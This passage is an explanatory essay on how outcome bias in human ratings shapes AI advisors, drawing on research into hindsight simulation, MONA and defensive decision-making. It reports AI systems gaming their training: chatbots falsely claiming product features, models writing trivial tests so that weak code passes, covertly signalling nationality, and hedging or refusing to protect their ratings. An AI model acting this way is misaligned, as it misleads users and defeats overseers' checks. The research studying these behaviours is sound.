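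The same error can occur even when no cases are thrown away. In return-conditioned learning, a model learns to predict which action someone took, given the situation and the result that followed. A user then asks it for the action that goes with a very good result. In the example, only gambles led to 100, so a model asked for 100 will gamble every time and usually get nothing. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) analyse this failure in *You Can't Count on Luck*. Asking for a particular result works only if that result depends on the decision maker's actions and not on chance.

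Their remedy, ESPER, groups similar cases and replaces each case's result with its group's average. In the example, every gamble would then count as 10, including those that paid 100, and a model asked for the highest average would choose the certain 60. The hard part is forming groups that don't separate lucky cases from unlucky ones. To do this, ESPER trains one network to describe what the decision maker did and penalises it if the description helps to predict chance events. In tests that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, ESPER's results were much closer to those requested. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) take a related approach in *Dichotomy of Control*, which removes information about chance events from the description of the future that the model is asked to bring about.

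Both methods need enough similar cases to tell skill from luck, and there are few when a client's question is nearly unique. A developer can get some of the same protection more simply by choosing cases based on the average numerical rating a reward model predicts, rather than on what happened to each client.

People make this mistake when they look for experts among those who have predicted something remarkable. Suppose two economists each make 1,000 forecasts of whether a crash will happen, and it happens 50 times. The careful one predicts a crash 10 times and is right 6 times. The reckless one predicts a crash 200 times at random and is right 10 times. A correct crash prediction is therefore more likely to have come from the reckless economist, by 10 to 6. Yet the reckless economist also raises 190 false alarms, while the careful one raises 4.

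In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) found that forecasters who were more often right about extreme events tended to have worse records overall. They found this in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. A forecaster who overreacts to weak evidence makes more extreme predictions, and some of them come true. A list of these successes leaves out the false alarms, which appear in the forecaster's full record.

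Investors in the Tilburg experiment created a milder version of this incentive. Extra risk significantly changed the agent's reward only after a win, so an agent who wanted a larger reward had a reason to take more risk than the investor would have approved beforehand.

### Rewarding a lucky guess

A language model can also gamble by stating an answer it doesn't know. If it guesses a stranger's birthday, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess scores at least as well on average as admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently after training.

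A model's correct guess is luck, because the model had no information that could have shown the guess would be right. The grader sees only that the answer was correct and rewards the guess as if it were knowledge. A client grades the same way when praising an advisor for a share tip that makes money and forgetting the ones that don't.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. At 90% it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. A guess made below the required confidence can still be right, but such guesses lose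 points on average.

The choice of grading can change which model looks better. In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. If only correct answers count, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If each wrong answer also loses a point, so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

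## When do they reward hedging?

Ratings given after the outcome can make an advisor too cautious as well as too bold. A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, but too large a penalty also discourages useful answers. Under the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, if the required confidence is 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know", even though many users would be glad to have an answer that is right 80% of the time. A client who blames an advisor heavily for failures and gives little credit for successes creates a similar penalty.

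An advisor can avoid some of this blame by **hedging**, or giving safer, vaguer or more conditional advice than the evidence warrants. Caution that the evidence supports isn't hedging. For example, a physician might recommend a bypass unless the patient's own risk of dying from it is above one in three. This advice is conditional, but it is precise and the patient can use it.

### Does bad luck cost more than good luck earns?

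Suppose raters start from q, the expected value of the advice. They add g points for each unit of good luck and subtract b points for each unit of bad luck. Good and bad luck cancel on average, so each contributes the same amount, s, which is the size of the luck multiplied by its probability. Then

average rating = q + gs − bs = q − (b − g)s

An 80% chance of $300 is worth $240 on average. A win is $60 of good luck and a loss is $240 of bad luck, so s is 0.8 × 60 = 0.2 × 240 = 48. A certain $200 involves no luck and gets a rating of 200. The gamble's average rating is 240 − 48(b − g), which is lower than 200 if b exceeds g by more than about 0.83, a large difference. But if the safe option paid $230, a difference of more than about 0.21 would be enough to give the worse advice the better rating. When g is larger than b, risky advice gets more credit than it deserves.

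Ghiţă (2021), in *Accounting Information and Discretionary Evaluations*, compared rewards for good and bad luck in an online experiment in which 258 people worked in pairs, as supervisor and employee, for eight rounds. The company made a high profit if a computer drew a winning ball from a bag of ten. Two balls were winners at the start, and the employee could turn up to five more into winners at a cost of 20 points each, so the chance of a high profit ranged from 20% to 70%. The supervisor, who earned more when profit was high, then gave the employee a bonus of up to 200 points from a separate fund.

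Every supervisor saw how many balls the employee had bought. About half also saw the profit, which gave no further information about the employee's effort. For the same number of balls, supervisors who saw a high profit paid about as much as those who saw no profit figure, while supervisors who saw a low profit paid about 20 points less. Ghiţă had predicted the opposite, that supervisors would be more generous with good luck because employees would find that fair. The 20-point difference is significant in a one-tailed test but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-tailed one, so the evidence for it is fairly weak.

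Evaluators can take off more for a failure than they add for a success without blaming asymmetrically. Employees who had bought four balls had a 60% chance of a high profit, so a low profit was more surprising than a high one. On average, they received 150 points after a high profit and 116 after a low one. Weighted by probability, these bonuses average 136, almost the same as the 137 points given by supervisors who didn't see the profit. Seeing the profit also made little difference to the average bonus for employees who had bought three balls. Employees who had done the most, by buying five balls, lost the most when supervisors saw their profit. Their bonuses were 171 after a high profit and 136 after a low one, a weighted average of about 160, compared with 180 from supervisors who didn't see the profit.

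That loss was enough to change which purchase earned employees the most. Buying five balls instead of none cost 100 points and raised the average bonus by 119 points when supervisors saw only the purchase, but by 95 when they also saw the profit. In the last four rounds, employees whose supervisors saw the profit bought about half a ball less than the others, a marginally significant difference. Employees had no safer project to switch to, so the experiment is evidence of asymmetric blame but not of hedging.

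Two-thirds of the supervisors who saw the profit said a fair bonus should depend at least partly on it. But 24 of the 65 believed paying for purchases alone would motivate the employee best, and even they paid about 23 points more after a high profit.

Other evidence, however, suggests that good outcomes raise rewards more than bad outcomes lower them. In the Tilburg experiment, a win raised the agent's reward by slightly more than a loss lowered it. Garvey and Milbourn (2003), in *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation*, found that companies pay executives for good luck but don't punish them for bad luck, where luck means market or sector performance. Francis, Hasan and colleagues (2013) found the same for vice presidents in data from 1992 to 2007. Later research at Drexel University, summarised in LeBow College of Business' *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (2022), instead found that good luck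 raises executive pay about as much as bad luck lowers it.

How companies pay managers may be a poor guide to how people rate advice. Francis and colleagues suggest that firms may shield managers from bad results to keep them from leaving for other jobs, and clients have no such reason to rate a chatbot leniently. Still, the direction of the asymmetry varies from one setting to another, so a developer would have to measure it in its own users' ratings.

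### How raters score a safe choice

Baron and Hershey's roulette-wheel experiment allows a direct check of whether ratings favoured safe choices, because participants rated both options under each result. For the choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, the average ratings, weighted by how often each result would occur, are

- Certain $200: 0.8 × 9.3 + 0.2 × 15.1 = 10.5
- 80% chance of $300: 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × (−6.5) = 4.7

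An advisor who wanted good ratings would recommend the certain $200, although the gamble is worth $40 more on average. The same calculation favours the safe option by more for two other pairs, but the two options in each of those pairs are worth the same on average.

| Safe option | Gamble | Average rating of safe option | Average rating of gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 80% chance of $300 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
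| $100 | 50% chance of $200 | 15.3 | −3.0 |
| $20 | 10% chance of $200 | 14.0 | −3.6 |

These gaps may have little to do with outcome bias. Participants may simply have preferred certain money, as many people do, and Baron and Hershey collected no blind ratings that could rule this out. In all three pairs, participants rated the safe option higher when the gamble would have won than they rated the gamble when it did win. They therefore favored the safe option whatever the result, and might have done so without knowing the results.

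A fourth pair supports this explanation, though not conclusively. It offered a 25% chance of $200 or a 20% chance of $300, a quarter of the chances in the first pair. Participants gave a rating of 5.2 to the man who chose the $300 gamble and lost, compared with −6.5 for the man who did so in the first pair. Both men ended up with nothing and would have had $200 if they had chosen the other option. Participants may have rated the man in the first pair lower because only he had given up a certain $200. But he had also lost a gamble with an 80% chance of winning, and participants may find it easier to forgive a loss that was likely from the start.

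A reward model trained on averages like these would score the certain $200 higher whether the raters disliked risk beforehand or blamed the loser afterwards. An AI advisor would have the same incentive to recommend the certain option in both cases, though the remedy would depend on the cause.

### Doctors and managers who protect themselves

People have an especially strong reason to hedge when their judges see only the failures. A patient may sue over a missed cancer, but seldom over an unnecessary scan that found nothing. In **defensive medicine**, doctors make decisions mainly to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient. It includes *assurance* behaviour, such as ordering unneeded tests and referrals, and *avoidance* behaviour, such as turning away high-risk patients or refusing to do risky operations that would help them.

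*The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians* (Kakemam, Arab-Zozani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 surveys covering 14,603 physicians. The share who practised defensive medicine ranged from 6.7% to 99.8%. In one American survey of 824 physicians in high-risk specialties, it was 93%. Estimates of the annual cost in the United States range from $46 billion to $300 billion.

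These figures depend heavily on how a survey defines and counts defensive behaviour. The survey of 45 Dutch neurosurgeons that produced the 6.7% figure also produced one of 64.4%. A percentage can also be high even when doctors rarely behave defensively. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* found that 84.4% of 211 physicians reported at least one defensive behaviour "sometimes" or more often, but their average answer across ten behaviours was 2.1 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

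The link to blame is plausible but hard to measure. *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims* reports a 2023 survey of 1,797 physicians in Egypt. In the survey, 89.6% said they avoided high-risk procedures and 84.9% said they ordered unnecessary tests. Physicians who had faced malpractice claims scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale of defensiveness, in an analysis that adjusted for age and sex. Surgeons and obstetricians were the most defensive, and if they also face more claims, their specialty could explain part of the difference.

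Managers hedge too, even when no court is involved. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a **defensive decision** as one where the manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another for self-protection. On average, managers said 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their ten were defensive. The true numbers may be higher, since people have little reason to admit this and managers might have been reluctant to forward the survey to subordinates whose answers could embarrass them.

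One typical defensive decision is to hire consultants after making up one's mind, so that they can take the blame if the plan fails. Another is to buy an investment one thinks is overpriced because everyone else is buying it. A defensive choice only has to be easy to excuse, so it can still be risky for the organisation, as the second example is. An AI advisor could likewise protect its ratings by recommending whatever most people already do.

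*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 315 managers in a large organisation were given a scenario. The scenario varied whether the team made it safe to admit mistakes and whether its leader was open and sincere. Managers made more defensive decisions when both safety and sincerity were missing, and a sincere leader could make up for an unsafe team. The experiment provides better evidence than the surveys do that fear of blame causes defensive decisions, though it concerns imagined situations. A first estimate is that the organisation lost opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue through such decisions.

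### The hot stove effect

An advisor can also become too cautious when its raters treat good and bad luck alike. Mark Twain wrote that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) describe this **hot stove effect** in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. It is why repeated retraining can leave unlucky advice underrated.

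Suppose safe advice always gives a result of 60, while risky advice has a 70% chance of giving 100 and otherwise gives 0. The risky advice is better, with an average of 70. A learner tries it twice and drops it permanently unless the results average above 60. That requires both tries to succeed, which happens 49% of the time, so 51% of such learners abandon the better advice.

Denrell gives an example of a learner that samples a disappointing option less instead of dropping it. The option's results average zero in the long run. The learner observes two results, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two results average +1, the learner's final estimate is, on average, 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, it is −2/3, because one new result does little to dilute the bad start. The two starts are equally likely, so the estimates are too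 low overall.

The size of the underestimate depends on how widely the results vary. The average estimate is −0.14 when their standard deviation is 1 and −0.71 when it is 5, so the error is largest for risky advice. Better statistics only partly correct it. Denrell shows that if a learner weighs the evidence correctly and results follow a bell curve, the average estimate is right, but more than half of learners still get an estimate that is too low. A developer that trains a single advisor is therefore more likely than not to get a pessimistic one.

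The bias fades as results accumulate, so it should matter little for questions that millions of people ask and more for rare ones. Denrell and March point out that slower learning also reduces it, because the learner gives an unlucky option more chances. But the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad. That may be acceptable for advice about which phone to buy, but it is harder to defend when clients are risking their health or savings.

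### What hedging looks like in advice

An advisor can hedge without recommending a different option, by changing the wording. The table lists statements an advisor might make to the man considering a bypass, and why each would make it hard for a rater to blame the advisor afterwards.

| Form of hedging | Example | Protection from blame |
|---|---|---|
| Vague probability | "There is a real chance of complications." | If he dies, "a real chance" sounds like a serious warning. If he lives, it sounds like routine caution. |
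| Advice on both sides | "Surgery could transform your life, but many people prefer to avoid the risk." | Whichever happens, the advisor mentioned it. |
| Deference to the default | "You could carry on with your current treatment for now." | If he dies at 65, the cause appears to be his illness. |
| Refusal | "Only your surgeon can advise you on this." | The surgeon is responsible for the recommendation. |

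Each of these sentences could be appropriate in some conversation, but they become hedging when the advisor has good grounds to say more. By the count of years used earlier, the operation adds 3.8 years to this man's life on average. If an advisor's caution led a hundred such men to decline it, about eight would avoid dying in surgery, but the group would lose about 380 years of life. Relatives can point to a death in surgery, but nobody can identify the years a particular man would have gained.

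Vague wording can also make a forecaster look more accurate than anyone could be. The *Brier score* measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. An advisor who says so has an average error of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

and no other number would do better. A second advisor says that the event "could well happen". If raters take this to mean 80% when the event occurs and 30% when it doesn't, the advisor's apparent error is

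0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.06

The second advisor looks four times as accurate as the first but knows no more. These readings are invented for the example, but hindsight bias makes such generous readings likely. A rater who now feels that the event was inevitable can easily believe that the advisor meant that too. A stated probability is much harder to reinterpret.

Ratings at the end of a conversation may discourage this kind of vagueness, since a client who came for an answer can see that they didn't get one. But an advisor can improve these ratings by raising the client's hopes, a weakness that Liang and colleagues identified. If the developer collects ratings after the outcome instead, the advisor may do better by lowering those hopes. A job seeker who expects to search for a year will be pleased with an offer after six months, while one who expected to search for three will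 be disappointed.

### Predicting gambling or hedging

The job seeker's expectation is a *reference point*, the result that a rater treats as neither good nor bad. It partly determines whether asymmetric blame has any effect. Suppose raters count each point below the reference point twice as heavily as each point above it. The two options are a guaranteed 60 points and a 60% chance of 110 points (otherwise 0), which is worth 66 on average.

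If the reference point is 60, the certain option gets a rating of 0 and the gamble gets 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 2 × 60 = −18, so the safer, worse advice gets the higher rating. If the reference point is 0, no result counts as a loss, and the gamble rates higher, at 66 to 60. If it is 110, no result counts as a gain. The certain option gets −100 and the gamble gets −88, so the better advice still rates higher. Blaming failures more than crediting successes therefore penalises risk only when the possible results fall on both sides of the reference point.

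Users of the same product may judge outcomes against different reference points in different kinds of conversation. Investors who hope to double their money might click thumbs-up only for a very large gain, while patients might complain only when something goes wrong. A reward model trained on both groups' ratings could push the advisor towards gambling with savings and being too cautious about health. The table shows the expected effect of each kind of label, assuming nothing else in training corrects for it.

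| What the rater reports | Reference point | Likely effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| A score that rises in a straight line with the result | Any | Neither, given enough results for every kind of advice |
| The same score, but with fewer new results for advice that starts badly | Any | Hedging |
| A score that counts losses more than equal gains | Between the possible results | Hedging |
| A score that counts gains more than equal losses | Between the possible results | Gambling |
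| Satisfied or not | A result that safe advice always reaches | Hedging |
| Satisfied or not | A result that only risky advice can reach | Gambling |
| Which of two results was better | The result of the other option | Whatever wins more often, even if its rare losses are large |
| Complaints only | A result bad enough to complain about | Hedging, including refusal |
| Praise only | An outstanding result | Gambling |
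| Whether a loosely worded forecast came true | What the rater now thinks was predictable | Vague wording |

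## Does showing raters the consequences still produce a better AI advisor?

Ratings given before the outcome are also flawed, because an advisor can raise them with false promises. Liang and colleagues trained some chatbots on these ratings and others on ratings given after raters saw simulated consequences. People made much better decisions with the second group. But bad results in these experiments came mostly from facts the chatbot already had, so luck could not distort the ratings much.

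### How hindsight simulation works

In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products. The chatbot can see each product's features, and the shopper can't. One shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A has it and costs $1,860, and option C has it and costs $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. Producing one training label takes four steps:

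1. The chatbot answers the shopper's questions about the three televisions.
2. A larger language model, which plays the shopper, buys one of them or leaves without buying.
3. The system reveals what came of the decision, for example that the new television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. The simulated shopper compares this visit with a visit to a second shop, which has its own chatbot, and says which service was more satisfactory.

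Training on immediate ratings skips step 3. The consequence generally has to come from a *world model*, a program that predicts what follows from an action, but here it came from the shop's own product data.

Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of two small chatbots. They also checked the simulated shopper against real people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. It preferred the same shop as the majority every time and made the same purchasing decisions 95% of the time.

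### Why immediate ratings reward false hope

Liang and colleagues score a purchase as 1 if the product has the required feature and −1 if it doesn't. Buying nothing scores 0. If the shopper also cares about price, a suitable purchase scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so option A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that one does, and the shopper is 95% sure the claim is true. The foresight value, which is what the shopper expects, is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. After an accurate answer, the shopper would have left with an expected value of 0, so the false claim gets the higher immediate rating. The hindsight value of the false claim is −1, so the accurate answer gets the higher rating if the shopper rates after the purchase.

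Many consequences take longer to appear than a missing feature. Liang and colleagues prove that the longer raters wait, the closer their preferences come to those of someone who could see everything that will ever follow. Suppose the reward in each period lies between r_min and r_max, and a delay of one period multiplies its value by γ. If the rater waits N periods, the part of the comparison still missing is at most

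γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

For example, if a client's benefit each month is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total discounted benefit is at most 10. A rating after one month could miss up to 8.1 of that, and a rating after two years could miss at most 0.7.

Waiting lets the rater see more of what follows a decision, but the rating can still depend on luck. The proof assumes the summed-reward model that Knox and colleagues describe, in which a rater comparing two sequences of events prefers the one with more total reward, apart from random errors. Under this model, even a rater who waited forever could prefer a bad decision that ended well to a good one that ended badly.

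### What the experiments found

Training one chatbot on immediate ratings with PPO, which uses a reward model, raised its average satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average score of shoppers' decisions fell to −0.71. Training on *partial hindsight*, which reveals only some of the consequences, gave a satisfaction rating of 0.41 and a decision score of 0.18. With immediate ratings, two methods that learn directly from comparisons without a reward model had somewhat better decision scores than PPO, at −0.51 and −0.49.

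Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, with a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on partial hindsight. Participants learned which feature they needed, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product had the feature. Participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The study used returns to measure regret.

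| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The 0.05 gap between the immediate ratings is well within chance variation, so participants' first impressions did not distinguish the better advisor from the worse one. The two advisors differed mainly in accuracy. Across the ten scenarios, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had a hallucination rate of 80%, compared with 0% for the other.

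The 200 participants read replies that the chatbots had generated in advance for only ten scenarios, so the evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The chatbot trained on hindsight did better in most of the scenarios.

The version that Liang and colleagues published in 2026 adds two tasks, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Hindsight training did better than training on immediate ratings across the three tasks. It also did better on general tests of truthfulness such as TruthfulQA, even though each chatbot had trained on a single task.

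### Where luck could have entered

If a shopper relies on a chatbot's description and the television they buy lacks a feature they wanted, that is strong evidence that the advice was bad, because an accurate description would not have led them to buy the wrong television.

Raters could also have found these errors without seeing the outcome. Someone with the product list could have caught the false claim before anyone bought anything.

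A fact check isn't always enough, though. Liang and colleagues give the example of code that fits a curve to data. A curve through every point can look better than one that misses a few, yet predict new data badly. A rater without expertise may see the fault only when someone tries both curves on new data. With plenty of new data, the result again depends more on the quality of the code than on luck.

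Buying a television with unspecified features comes closest to a gamble. In the 8K example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that option B had 8K resolution, and the shopper bought it. The one trained on partial hindsight recommended option C. Another shopper wanted to watch 3D films, and the listing for the cheapest television, at $953, had no information about 3D. The first chatbot said the television could play them. The second pointed out the missing information and recommended a suitable television for $1,475.

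Liang and colleagues treat both claims about unspecified features as false, so neither example includes a guess that turned out to be right. Suppose 90% of televisions with no stated resolution did have 8K. A chatbot that stated as fact that such a television had 8K would please nine shoppers in ten, and an accurate warning that the listing didn't give the resolution might look like needless hedging. The tenth would end up with a television without 8K, having taken a risk without knowing it.

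*Machine Bullshit* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing what a chatbot claims with what it had been told. The experiment uses 3,600 versions of the shopping task in which the required feature is present, absent or unknown. A confident claim about an unknown feature counts against the chatbot, even if the product turns out to match the claim. Training on human feedback can make a chatbot's claims less truthful by this standard too.

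Hindsight simulation could also introduce luck that the shopping task lacks. Liang and colleagues' algorithm simulates one future before each rating. Raters who saw the man die in a simulated bypass might mark the advice down, unless the developer averaged over many simulated futures. The simulated odds would also have to be right. If the world model put the risk of death at 40%, surgery would appear to give the man 9 more years on average instead of 13.8. Those 9 years are less than the 10 he can expect without surgery.

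A chatbot might also learn to hedge. In the human study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that wrongly said no product was suitable would have kept its rating. In one example from the study materials, a shopper asked for a cordless vacuum cleaner and bought nothing after the chatbot said that two models weren't cordless because their listings didn't specify a power type. Comparing two shops during training should discourage this, since a chatbot that finds a suitable product will usually be preferred to one that doesn't.

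### Training on approval instead of results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead propose keeping results out of the ratings. They are concerned about *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. They worry most about hacks that take several steps, because the early steps can look harmless.

An AI careers advisor that learns from ratings given when clients find work could raise its ratings by predicting a three-year search in the first conversation, so that clients are delighted to get an offer after one year. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward this prediction because it credits actions for later rewards.

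MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It gives each step credit only for

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a written formula, but the estimate must not depend on what the step led to. This makes it an ex-ante judgment, with an outcome weight of zero. The careers advisor would gain nothing from the client's later delight, and an overseer who knew the job market would have no reason to approve the gloomy forecast.

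Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program earned its reward by passing them. If the task is to recognise isosceles triangles, for example, a model can write ten tests whose correct answer is "yes" and then a program that always answers "yes". Ordinary training led to easy tests like these, high rewards and poor programs. MONA used the same scores but gave the test-writing step no credit for the program's later success. The model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests.

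In the second setting, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but wrote that an English applicant with the same figures had "very little disposable income". With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality. In the third setting, a simple grid game, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera and score twice, while the MONA agent did not.

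In a further test on the loan task that bears directly on hindsight simulation, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval for that summary. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because this improved the copy's decisions. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences. They suggest a ranking of six kinds of approval from safest to least safe, in which the two that use simulated consequences come fourth and fifth and using real results comes last. They leave testing the ranking in realistic settings to later work.

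### What approval costs

MONA cannot correct a fault that fits into a single message. If a false claim about 8K resolution convinces the overseer, MONA will reward it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't solve sycophancy and that a system still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results. Liang and colleagues set out to fix this problem.

Farquhar and colleagues would use other methods against single-step faults, such as giving overseers more help in checking answers. They think combining these methods with MONA will be safer than hindsight feedback for future systems with superhuman abilities. In early 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, which would include shops' chatbots.

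Approval also limits a system to strategies whose value the overseer can recognise. When the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to top players. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rejected it. If the approval equals the true value of each step, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, MONA finds the best strategy. If it equals the value of each step when an expert takes over afterwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But real overseers make mistakes. One who favours a pointless X-ray, as Baron and Hershey's participants did, will pass that preference on to the system, and patients' results will not correct it.

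*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports that agents in the grid game didn't learn to do the task well enough when a trained model supplied the approval, though longer training might change this. The paper also considers AI systems that run scientific experiments. An overseer who approves experiments that give statistically significant results brings back the incentive for false discoveries, but checking only whether the system followed a registered plan may be too restrictive for it to discover anything.

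### Advisors trained on later results in 2026

Researchers have continued to train advisors on later results, often with AI agents receiving the advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a small model to advise an agent partway through a task and rewards the advice according to how the task turns out, so nobody has to rate the individual steps. An advisor trained with one agent also improved the work of three others. Outcome feedback suits such tasks well because a developer can repeat them many times and average out the luck.

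Learning from single failures is riskier, since Nakayashiki found that models draw false lessons from them. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) trains an advisor on what would have helped an agent that failed. The advisor fills in fixed fields from a list of permitted values, which leaves little room for vague wording but doesn't show whether a failure was bad luck. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), which derives ideas from known solutions, warns that ideas found in hindsight may be poor targets for a model that has to plan ahead. Where a program can check answers, the paper proposes testing an idea by giving it to the model and seeing whether the model then solves the problem.

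*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) deals with luck more directly. It trains a model to run simulated businesses in which decisions can take weeks to pay off. The simulator runs four different continuations from the same morning, all with the same history and random events. If a large customer leaves by chance, it leaves in all four versions, so none looks better just because it avoided that loss.

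Exposing the versions to the same luck makes comparisons more precise if the developer records how much better one version did than the other. If the developer records only which version won, using the same luck can favour a worse option that usually wins, like the one in Loewenfeld's first pair of lotteries.

*ReLiveGym* (2026) tests agents on weeks of replayed real events. One of its methods starts three agents and, each day, accepts commitments only from the agent with the best record so far. It also drops poor performers on days 2 and 7, when luck can still decide the ranking.

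For systems with human users, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour at different times after a conversation. A developer can then see which behaviour a system is exploiting and penalise it. These predictions should be steadier than one user's result because they are based on the conversation and can't include later luck. But users may keep returning to an advisor for reasons other than good advice.

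### Which feedback suits which task

Hindsight feedback works best when a bad result usually means bad advice and the rater would have trouble spotting the fault before seeing the result. This is often true of product recommendations and computer code, and of factual claims about a tenant's rights if a court soon settles the matter. The advisor must also be unable to influence how the result is measured, which is easier to ensure with a product list than with a client's satisfaction after months of conversation.

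Approval in advance is better when the rater can follow the reasons for the advice and the result depends heavily on chance, as with the recommendation to operate in the bypass case or advice to hold a broad mix of shares. It is also safer when an advisor deals with the same client many times and could use early conversations to prepare for a good rating later.

It is harder to tell whether showing raters the consequences helps when the advice is to start a business. The rater may not know whether the advisor described the market accurately, and a sound business can still fail through bad luck. Rating the advice immediately would reward the advisor for sounding convincing, while a rating two years later would depend partly on luck.

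## Can raters be kept from being swayed by the outcome?

A developer may need ratings from people who know how the advice turned out. Brownback and Kuhn tested whether full information about the advisor would keep luck from affecting such ratings. They showed people exactly how much effort someone had made for them.

Each round paired a principal with an agent. The principal had $7 and would win another $6 if a six-sided die landed on a winning number. Only one number won at first, but the agent, who had $13, could buy up to four more for 50 cents each. The principal always saw how many the agent had bought, and could then destroy up to $4 of the agent's money, paying 25 cents for each dollar destroyed. The 266 participants, students at two American universities, played 13 rounds and changed partners after each one.

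Some principals also saw the die roll before deciding on the punishment. For the same purchase, they punished the agent $0.67 less after a win than after a loss. Each number the agent bought lowered the punishment by $0.36, so a win reduced it by about as much as buying almost two extra numbers. Brownback and Kuhn equate the effect of a win to 1.4 standard deviations of effort.

Other principals had to decide before they saw the die, so they couldn't react to luck. They responded more to effort, lowering the punishment by $0.57 for each number. Brownback and Kuhn describe this response as twice as strong in their introduction, but by their estimates it is 58% stronger, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). These figures come from their January 2019 working paper. Their journal article, published later that year, has the same main conclusions.

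Agents who had bought fewer than four numbers bought 0.12 more in the next round for every extra dollar of punishment. Those who had bought all four bought about 0.2 fewer, so punishing a diligent agent for an unlucky roll made that agent less diligent.

### People choose to look

In another version, principals learned what the agent had bought, then chose whether to see the die before or after setting the punishment. They would see it at the end of the round anyway, so they lost nothing by waiting. Brownback and Kuhn varied the price of looking early, and later offered the same choice to people recruited online who had no stake in the game.

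| Price of seeing the result early | Principals who looked | Third parties who looked |
|---|---|---|
| They had to pay | 30% | 22% |
| Free | 90% | 72% |
| They received money | 70% | 58% |

Having the choice didn't make principals fairer. They lowered the punishment by only $0.07 for each number the agent had bought, a weaker response to effort than in either of the other versions.

The 99 third parties who always saw the result were biased too, though they had no money at stake on the die. They spent their own money to punish agents, and punished them $0.28 less after a win and $0.20 less for each number bought. Brownback and Kuhn again equate the effect of luck with 1.4 standard deviations of effort, but measured in numbers bought, a win was worth about 1.4 to third parties and 1.9 to principals. Disappointment at losing can't explain the third parties' bias, and hiring neutral raters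 won't remove outcome bias if they know the outcome.

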